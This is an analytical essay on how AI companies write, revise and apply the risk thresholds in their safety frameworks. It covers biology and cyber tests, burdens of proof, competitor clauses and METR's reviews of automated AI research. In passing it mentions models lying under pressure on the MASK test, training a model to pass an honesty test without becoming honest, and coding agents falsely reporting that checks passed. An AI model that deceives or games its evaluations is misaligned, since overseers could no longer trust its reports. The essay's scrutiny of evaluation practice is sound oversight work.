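Anthropic described this change in two ways. On its policy page, Anthropic said it had revised the threshold to track the threat more closely. Two days later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it said the change clarified what it had meant all along, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic added that its earlier arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

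In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz called this a weakening of the policy and said the new threshold was "strictly harder" to pass. He objected that Anthropic was treating a shortage of top specialists as the only barrier that mattered. He is right that the threshold now requires greater ability, but it is not strictly harder to pass, because the level of harm it requires is lower. A model that could replace a leading specialist in making something about as deadly as COVID-19 would meet the new threshold but not the old one.

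Anthropic's claim that its old arguments still work is open to a similar objection. An argument that a model couldn't significantly help threat actors would still apply under the rewritten threshold, but an argument that the resulting weapon would be no worse than COVID-19 would not. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether Anthropic was right not to run new tests after rewriting the threshold.

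The rewording might already have changed whether some Anthropic models meet the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The February threshold was based on significant help for threat actors, so some of those models might have met it if the weapons they could help with would cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.

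Anthropic had less to gain from avoiding that finding than it would have had a year earlier, because since February crossing the threshold has not committed it to a pause. The company plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It lists much stronger protection against theft only as a recommendation for the industry. Wider filters might still annoy customers, and publicly announcing that a model could help create a new pandemic would attract attention from regulators. But Anthropic probably had less motive to bend this threshold than to drop its commitment to pause.

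### Clauses about competitors

All three companies have clauses that let them respond to what their rivals do. These clauses mostly change what a company must do after a model crosses a threshold, so they can weaken a rule without changing the threshold's wording.

GovAI recounts that in 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened the clause to cover cases where any developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that if it loosened its restrictions on these grounds, it would also press the US government for regulation.

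Before Version 3.0, Anthropic promised strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now promises more modest ones, which it will raise in certain circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a "highly capable" model like its own, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it does not promise to delay in that case.

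Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these circumstances apply. It is also unclear whether any of its own models count as "highly capable", which they do once the company concludes that they cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic declared that threshold met in November 2026 but did not name any model that had crossed it, so whether its promises now apply could depend on how it interprets its own definition.

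Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

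If a competitor starts selling a model as good at biology as Heron, with no filter, Heron's maker could argue that its own filter stops very few attackers, because they can use the other model. That argument is fair only while the other model remains available without a filter. The competitor may add one next month, or a government may order it to, and an unfiltered Heron would then be the easier source of help. If several companies each promise only to be somewhat safer than the worst, the worst company strongly influences how safe the others are. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, although OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

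### Should a threshold be easy to change?

The first companies to write thresholds knew little about the models they would have to judge. When Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023, language models were mostly used for chat. Keeping the original replication threshold or the three-month testing schedule for consistency would have taken effort without making anyone safer.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also disputes that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise. He points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have had the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund add that the company did not correct this impression.

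Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more positively. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, but fall behind. It could keep the promise and use its escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they preferred. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

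That last point weakens the defence a little. If outsiders never expected the company to keep its commitment, abandoning it reduced safety less, but other promises of the same kind are also worth less. Williams and Freund themselves worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding comparable transparency. They also suggested replacements that would have burdened Anthropic little, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

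Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because a rule that nobody can ever relax has to be lenient from the start. But in *Anthropic Risk Report* he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, and to make real sacrifices to do so, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons why it is an exception. He now expects any leading developer to change its threshold, or find a way around it, if a model technically crosses but seems harmless. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made mostly good decisions about what to release.

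This reasonably describes how companies behave, but it also means trusting their judgement, which advance commitments were supposed to make less necessary. The case for flexibility is strong when a company has learned something about the danger, but much weaker when it has learned only that compliance would be expensive.

### Learning or convenience?

The timing of a change is some evidence of whether commercial pressure influenced it. OpenAI changed its framework one day before a launch, and Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold two days before publishing a system card. But these companies release models so often that some changes will fall close to a launch by chance. A more informative test is whether the new wording changed the result for the model awaiting release. Dropping persuasion from OpenAI's framework apparently didn't change the result for its models. Anthropic says its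 rewording didn't change the result for Opus 4.8, but it could have made this easier to check by publishing a full assessment under both wordings.

Companies have tightened some of their rules and loosened others. Anthropic tightened its rules by adding thresholds for state weapons programmes and sabotage, and Google DeepMind did so by widening the group of people whose use of a model counts. However, Anthropic's additions put little burden on its business, while the promise it removed could have halted that business for years. For the sabotage threshold, for example, Anthropic plans to describe its models, monitoring and remaining risk in its reports.

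A company's reasons for relaxing a threshold are more convincing if it committed to them before it knew which model they would help. None of the three companies states, alongside each threshold, what evidence would justify relaxing it. Anthropic makes a partial commitment of this kind for its safety roadmap, a list of public goals for improving its protections. It says it will try not to make those goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", but it makes no equivalent promise about its capability thresholds.

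## How does a company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

To judge whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold, a company starts by testing it on stand-in tasks, because nobody can safely test it on the real ones. Staff choose the tests, draw out the model's best performance, score it and compare the scores with cut-offs. Experts then help interpret the results, and the company decides.

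In September 2026, Anthropic described these steps in the system card it published with Claude Mythos 5.1. The main biological question was whether the model could stand in for world-leading specialists and therefore met the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic decided that it did not meet the threshold.

### Choosing the tests

Each of Anthropic's automated tests covers a small part of what a weapon-maker would have to do. In one test, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will still assemble. A model could be excellent at this and still be of little use to an attacker who can't grow or spread anything.

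A company can tilt the result by choosing tests so hard that even a dangerous model fails. If the tests are so easy that harmless models pass, staff have good reason to discount a pass as evidence of danger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) gave results for 350 questions about fixing virology experiments. Every model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40 percent.

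Changing a test can also change the result. OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges with a harder one, on which models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower. It reran two older models on the new set so that readers could compare results fairly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led its Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on a virology test, but trailed by 0.55 to 0.59 after the company updated the test. The finding stayed the same because human experts averaged only 0.221, but a change of that size could matter near a cut-off.

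Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA orders that get past suppliers' safety screening, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work. This was the only automated biology test on which Mythos 5.1 scored well below the cut-off, so dropping it removes some reassuring evidence that a company looking for lenient results would have kept.

Outsiders can see which tests a company reports, and often who built them. They usually can't see which tests it considered and left out.

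### Drawing out the model's best performance

A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, so it would score low on tests of dangerous skills even if it had them. Companies therefore also test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the training that makes a model refuse. At Anthropic, the people testing Mythos 5.1 for dangerous biology skills generally used an early helpful-only version.

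That choice may have favoured clearing the model. Anthropic cleared it largely because of weaknesses such as poor judgement and a lack of new ideas, and suspected these were somewhat worse in the version the experts had used. It said similar weaknesses were easy to see in the finished model, but that the difference modestly reduced its confidence. Readers know about the problem only because Anthropic disclosed it.

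A model's test results also depend on how much time and computing power it gets. For a task on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. In a separate condition, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and it did better on every measure. Anthropic applied its cut-offs to the shorter version because human participants had only two to three hours and no earlier attempts to learn from. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but an attacker could run the model for longer than two hours.

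Sometimes elicitation fails by accident. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, was testing ChatGPT agent for OpenAI when the product apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after a single short step of reasoning, often about 15 seconds long. On some of the questions it then did worse than o3, an older model. OpenAI warned that its results were a lower bound on what the model could do. A company can fix a glitch like this after launch, which makes the model more capable than the version the testers cleared.

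Outside testers can check only part of this work. In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access to Claude Opus 5.5 to study its effect on AI research, and stated that it was not verifying compliance with any particular threshold. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, METR (2026) published observations, dated 23 September, of an early version. Neither review covered biology. The biology chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card draws on outside experts' ratings but does not include an outside organisation's verdict on whether the model crossed the threshold.

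### Scores and cut-offs

Anthropic sets a cut-off for each automated biology test, above which it calls a result notable. Mythos 5.1 exceeded most of them.

| Test | Cut-off | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Getting DNA designs past screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
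| Designing RNA and predicting its function | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above the cut-off |
| Predicting which viral shells assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | Above the cut-off |

The first three tests concern known weapons and the last two novel ones. Mythos 5.1 therefore exceeded the basic cut-off on both automated tests for novel weapons, the threshold Anthropic decided it had not crossed. These results are compatible with that decision because Anthropic uses the tests as rule-out evaluations. A low score would suggest that the model lacks a necessary skill, while a high score means only that the company can no longer exclude the danger on those grounds.

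The RNA task also has a higher cut-off, which a model passes if its average score beats the best human participant's. One of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts at the prediction part beat that score, but one success isn't enough to pass. If each attempt had a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about a 66 percent chance of at least one success. An average might therefore understate the danger if the attacker could tell which attempt had succeeded. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI instead gave a model credit if it succeeded at least once in twelve attempts.

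Companies rarely say what test score would lead them to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. In a comparison of 2025 frameworks, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly mapped its thresholds to particular tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The study graded written commitments, and a company may be more rigorous in practice. But when a company hasn't said in advance what a score would mean, outsiders can't tell whether it changed its mind after seeing the score.

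### What the experts add

The automated tests could not settle the question, so much of the decision on Mythos 5.1 rested on human judgement. Experts in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

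That disagreement is hard to interpret with so few people. The third chemist may have noticed errors that the others missed, or may have been worse at getting useful answers out of the model. Anthropic concedes that even experienced researchers struggle to get the most scientific help from a model. No expert gave a 4, which supports Anthropic's finding. However, the threshold is whether a whole team could manage without a leading specialist, and a model might make that possible even if no single expert would give it a 4.

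Anthropic tried to test this more directly by commissioning an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialists did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

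This is probably the most worrying biological result in the card. It still falls well short of showing that the model meets the threshold, because there were only five teams, the plans existed only on paper, and ordinary plant specialists are not among the world's leading weapons experts. The specialists also spotted a problem with combining certain resistance genes, which the model had failed to flag.

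Anthropic gave more weight to the weaknesses that its reviewers had found. The model kept returning to the same design, offered overoptimistic plans until somebody challenged it, and sometimes misrepresented earlier research. Anthropic concluded that these faults disqualified the model as a substitute for a scarce specialist. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is also reasonable to think that a well-funded team would have people who could catch many of the errors. Outsiders can read the summary and the ratings but not the conversations that would help them choose between these views.

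### The burden of proof

Suppose the staff testing Heron, the imaginary biology model, end up 30 percent confident that it meets the threshold. If the company requires safeguards unless staff are at least 95 percent confident that a model is below the threshold, Heron gets the safeguards. If it requires them only when staff are at least 95 percent confident that a model meets the threshold, Heron goes on sale without them. The two rules give opposite answers whenever staff's confidence that the model meets the threshold is between 5 and 95 percent, so the choice of rule can produce the lenient answer even if staff read every result correctly.

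The right burden of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. If unnecessary safeguards cost C, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does harm L, and the probability that the model is dangerous is p, then safeguards are worth having, assuming they work, when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. If L is 100 times C, the company should add safeguards once p exceeds about 1 percent.

A commercial conflict can distort this calculation even when everyone agrees on the evidence, because the company pays for the safeguards while most of the harm would fall on other people. If the company counted only a hundredth of that harm, it would wait until p reached 50 percent. These numbers are invented, and a company that cares about the public would count much more of the harm. A strict burden of proof is harder to defend when the required response is a pause of several years, because C is then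 enormous.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had to strengthen its protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic took a similar approach to known weapons in the Mythos 5.1 card. It wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passed the threshold, and treated it as if it did as a precaution. But when it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, even though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the 2025 rule, that much doubt might have been enough to require stronger protection.

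Anthropic expanded its biology safeguards for Mythos 5 and kept the expanded version for Mythos 5.1, so the negative finding did not leave either model with only the older filters. But Anthropic adopted those safeguards voluntarily, and can presumably relax them more easily than if its policy required them.

### Two strict findings and what they cost

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. The company described this as a proactive decision to err on the side of caution, but under its own rule the lack of a determination was enough to require the protections. It could still have avoided the expense by declaring Opus 4 far enough below the threshold, as it had with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

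The protections included filters that read requests and answers as they passed through the system, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said the filters needed only moderate extra computing power and would occasionally block legitimate questions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing the protections early because it expected a model to meet the threshold soon. It could therefore release Opus 4 and the protections together, so the strict finding took engineering time and computing power and inconvenienced some customers, but did not prevent the launch. Anthropic had also just narrowed its security standard to leave out sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet.

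OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI classed the agent as High in biology, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. The agent scored higher than earlier models on questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but below the median expert's 42 percent. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that mostly required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that some of its mistakes could set semi-experienced users back by months.

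OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had almost reached High, and that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. Its fixed 2021 baseline also guards against such improvements adding up unnoticed.

NTI's *Risky Business*, an article from a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for the industry. The decision deserves some of that praise, because OpenAI could have defended the opposite finding. But OpenAI released the product on the same day, so the decision evidently didn't prevent the launch. Outsiders couldn't tell how much the company had spent on the security that the High level requires. *ChatGPT Agent*, published the following week as a critique of the system card, noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether it met that standard, and that a claim to meet it would be "basically unfalsifiable from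 the outside".

Both companies made a strict finding when they could bear the commercial consequences. This is useful evidence that they don't always choose the finding that costs them least, but weak evidence of what they would do if a strict finding meant losing a major product. OpenAI's finding on Astra in August 2026 is more informative, because the Critical level also restricts development.

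### When the company reads the rule narrowly

A company can also avoid a strict answer by deciding that its rule doesn't apply, even if the rule includes a number. In August 2025, xAI published a framework with a limit on MASK, a test of how often a model lies under pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, a model had to be dishonest less than half the time. The institute noted that xAI had not tied this limit to any particular route to harm or to any safeguard.

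A week later, Gallagher recounts, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. The company replied that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. This argument has some merit, since a test built around conversations may predict little about how a model writes software. But coding models often work for long periods with little supervision, and a false report that a program passed its checks could do real damage. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for such models. The exemption is also less convincing because xAI hadn't included it in the framework a week earlier.

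xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but also describes it as just below the limit, which makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. The model complied, although not by a meaningful margin. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score near 50 percent by about three points in either direction. A company that trains a model until it gets under a published number may also have taught it to lie less on that test without making it much more honest elsewhere.

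Outsiders could still spot this problem because the limit and the scores were both public. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, by contrast, has no numerical limit that they could see a model exceed.

Google's disputed decision was whether it needed to retest a model. On 12 February 2026, it released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. Gallagher reports that the upgraded version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

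When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. When Gallagher's team followed up, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

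Google's first answer was misleading if that inference is right, and still not very satisfying if it is wrong, because people can misuse a mode that reasons much better even if the underlying model is unchanged. The puzzle scores suggest a material increase in performance, which was all the framework required for a new round of tests. They don't show that Deep Think was dangerous, since solving abstract puzzles is very different from building a weapon, and a mode that spends more computing power on each question should be expected to do better. Google may well have run the new tests, but its assurance gave users no results to examine.

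In the same month, OpenAI had a dispute over which safeguards the wording of its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had classed as High in cybersecurity.

### Biology and cybersecurity in late 2026

Anthropic has since concluded that two more models did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. On 22 September 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

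The evidence on Mythos 5.2 was mixed. According to the system card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' plans without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Most participants also said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Some teams also ran into operational problems, though these may have come from the software around the model, which Anthropic or an attacker could fix.

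A company would see rapid progress towards the threshold if it gave most weight to time saved, but very little if it gave most weight to whether the plans would work. Feasibility is probably the better guide to danger today, because a plan that doesn't work poses little threat even if it was produced quickly. But Anthropic hasn't said how high either figure would have to be for a model to cross the threshold.

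Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the threshold, though he disputes Anthropic's separate finding on AI research. He thinks these judgements usually turn out well but come down to "vibes", and he wants the company to say what result would have triggered the threshold. He also doubts that its method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic described mostly modest gains from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, much like the ones that led OpenAI to class ChatGPT agent as High.

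The November finding has a fairly small commercial effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic had therefore already restricted the most sensitive uses, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

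OpenAI had written thresholds for cybersecurity and concluded by September that Astra had met the highest one. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, so the company decides largely by comparing models. Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test Anthropic reported, and the company saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 safeguards that enforce the same rules as those on Opus 5, with a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false alarms.

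Six days later, Anthropic extended this approach to a cheaper model. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) states that this was the first Sonnet to launch with cyber safeguards like those on Anthropic's most capable models, because its cyber abilities were comparable to Opus 5's. Filters on an inexpensive model for everyday work may annoy many customers, so launching without them would have been more convenient. The decision followed the rule that a model as capable as one with safeguards should have them too, which outsiders can partly check from published scores. The rule doesn't help Anthropic decide when a model has become too capable for the existing safeguards.

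## What happened when outsiders rechecked one company's finding?

Outsiders can usually read a developer's finding on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, but they can't redo it. The best-documented exception concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February and August risk assessments on this subject and saw evidence for each that the public could not. It agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought that Anthropic had supported the February conclusion poorly, and that the August assessment made Anthropic's research seem to have sped up less than the private evidence suggested.

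Anthropic tracks this ability because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers in its policy very quickly.

### Three wordings in five months

In every 2026 version of the policy, the threshold covers AI that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Staff can't apply "dramatically accelerate" directly to evidence, so Anthropic adds a working definition. It wrote the first in February, replaced it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and revised the new one in July, a month before the August risk report.

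| Version | What Anthropic must find | Baseline | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | A model could "compress two years" of AI progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 | None |
| 3.1, 2 April | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress | For the doubling, the rate expected without significant help from AI | Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend "could lead" to more acceleration |
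| 3.4, 8 July | The same two routes | For the doubling, both that rate and the fastest extended rate seen without such help | As in April, but the trend "seems likely to lead" to more acceleration |

Doubling the rate of AI progress requires more than doubling each year's gain, because gains multiply from year to year. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together make training nine times as effective in a normal year. A company progressing at double the rate would have to make training 81 times as effective in one year, which would normally take two.

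The April version was probably easier to meet than the February one. Anthropic no longer had to find that a particular model could compress progress. It could instead look at its overall pace and count progress that it only expected. The new baseline could make the threshold easier or harder to meet, because progress without AI's help might by then have been faster or slower than in 2018–2024. Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some were substantive.

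The July version was harder to meet, and any pace that satisfies it would also have satisfied the April version. Suppose a company's fastest sustained progress before AI began to help was 10 points a year on some scale. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so it would now manage only 6 without AI, but it manages 13 with it. The company has crossed under the April wording, because 13 is more than twice 6, but under the July wording it would need 20, twice its earlier best.

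Anthropic wanted to exclude this kind of case. It explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI builds still better AI at a growing pace, and that AI which only offsets a slowdown might not lead there. That reason is sensible, but more than half of the example company's progress already comes from AI, which is worth knowing even if progress isn't about to speed up dramatically. The timing was also awkward. METR's review of the August report considered models as of 15 July, a week after the July version took effect, and the August result was close enough that the change might have mattered.

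### February's staff survey

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. It relied heavily on a small survey of its own staff about their use of the model.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

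Each of these faults could hide a real change. If 20 people answer a survey and none thinks a model can do a researcher's job, the share of all staff who think so could still be as high as 14 percent. If the survey allows only yes or no, someone who thinks the model does a tenth of the job gives the same answer as someone who thinks it does nine tenths. A larger sample would fix the first problem and more answer choices would fix the second, but neither would help if the whole staff misjudged the model in the same way.

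Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. This may have been carelessness, but a person might leave a question blank because they are unsure, and one unsure person can affect the result of a small survey.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, and had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before then. The later dispute was about this possibility.

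METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. The lack of public reports is fairly weak evidence by itself, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. Neither kind of evidence was available when Anthropic first released the model. Anthropic's staff may have had good reasons that they failed to write down, or they may have been lucky, and it's hard to tell which from a review three months later.

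Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes. METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It recommended a larger survey with finer-grained answers and more use of leading indicators, which are early signs of faster progress. Anthropic was reporting some leading indicators by August.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

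Over the summer, the question became harder to settle with tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. The model completed some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had completed. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

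This was reassuring about AI replacing researchers but much less so about AI speeding them up, because a model that needs supervision can still save a research team a lot of time.

Anthropic had run into the same problem with its own tests. According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that better models no longer score noticeably higher. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. Anthropic lowered its confidence but maintained that its models did not meet the threshold and that the overall risk from automated research was low. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

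Anthropic was less certain in the private version it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5 percent below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure acceleration nearly that precisely. "Less than 2" was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a figure of 1.1. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

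METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed it.

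METR did not overturn Anthropic's finding, but it objected that the public version made a close call look less close than it was. Its review came out sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime, so the review came too late to influence either release.

### How much faster was Anthropic improving?

On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October, based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

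Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the published figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
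| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and it thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public benchmark evidence is therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

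METR suggested two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could also exaggerate the change.

Other evidence supports a real acceleration. Anthropic's unreleased models continued the faster trend, which made a single jump a less likely explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. It also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the result.

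The threshold requires AI to be a large part of the cause of the acceleration, but the benchmark estimate doesn't identify the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so the published support for the 80 percent figure is limited.

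Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share of the acceleration is below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. In the formula he uses, the pace of improvement in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive but their compute stays the same, software improves about 3.5 times as fast. If they also get ten times the compute, it improves ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that this extra compute should get some of the credit for the acceleration.

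That argument matters because Anthropic's policy lists compute among the "other factors" that don't count as automation. But the policy's test is only whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and 40 percent might well be substantial. It is also debatable whether compute is a separate cause if a company bought it because AI had made its researchers faster.

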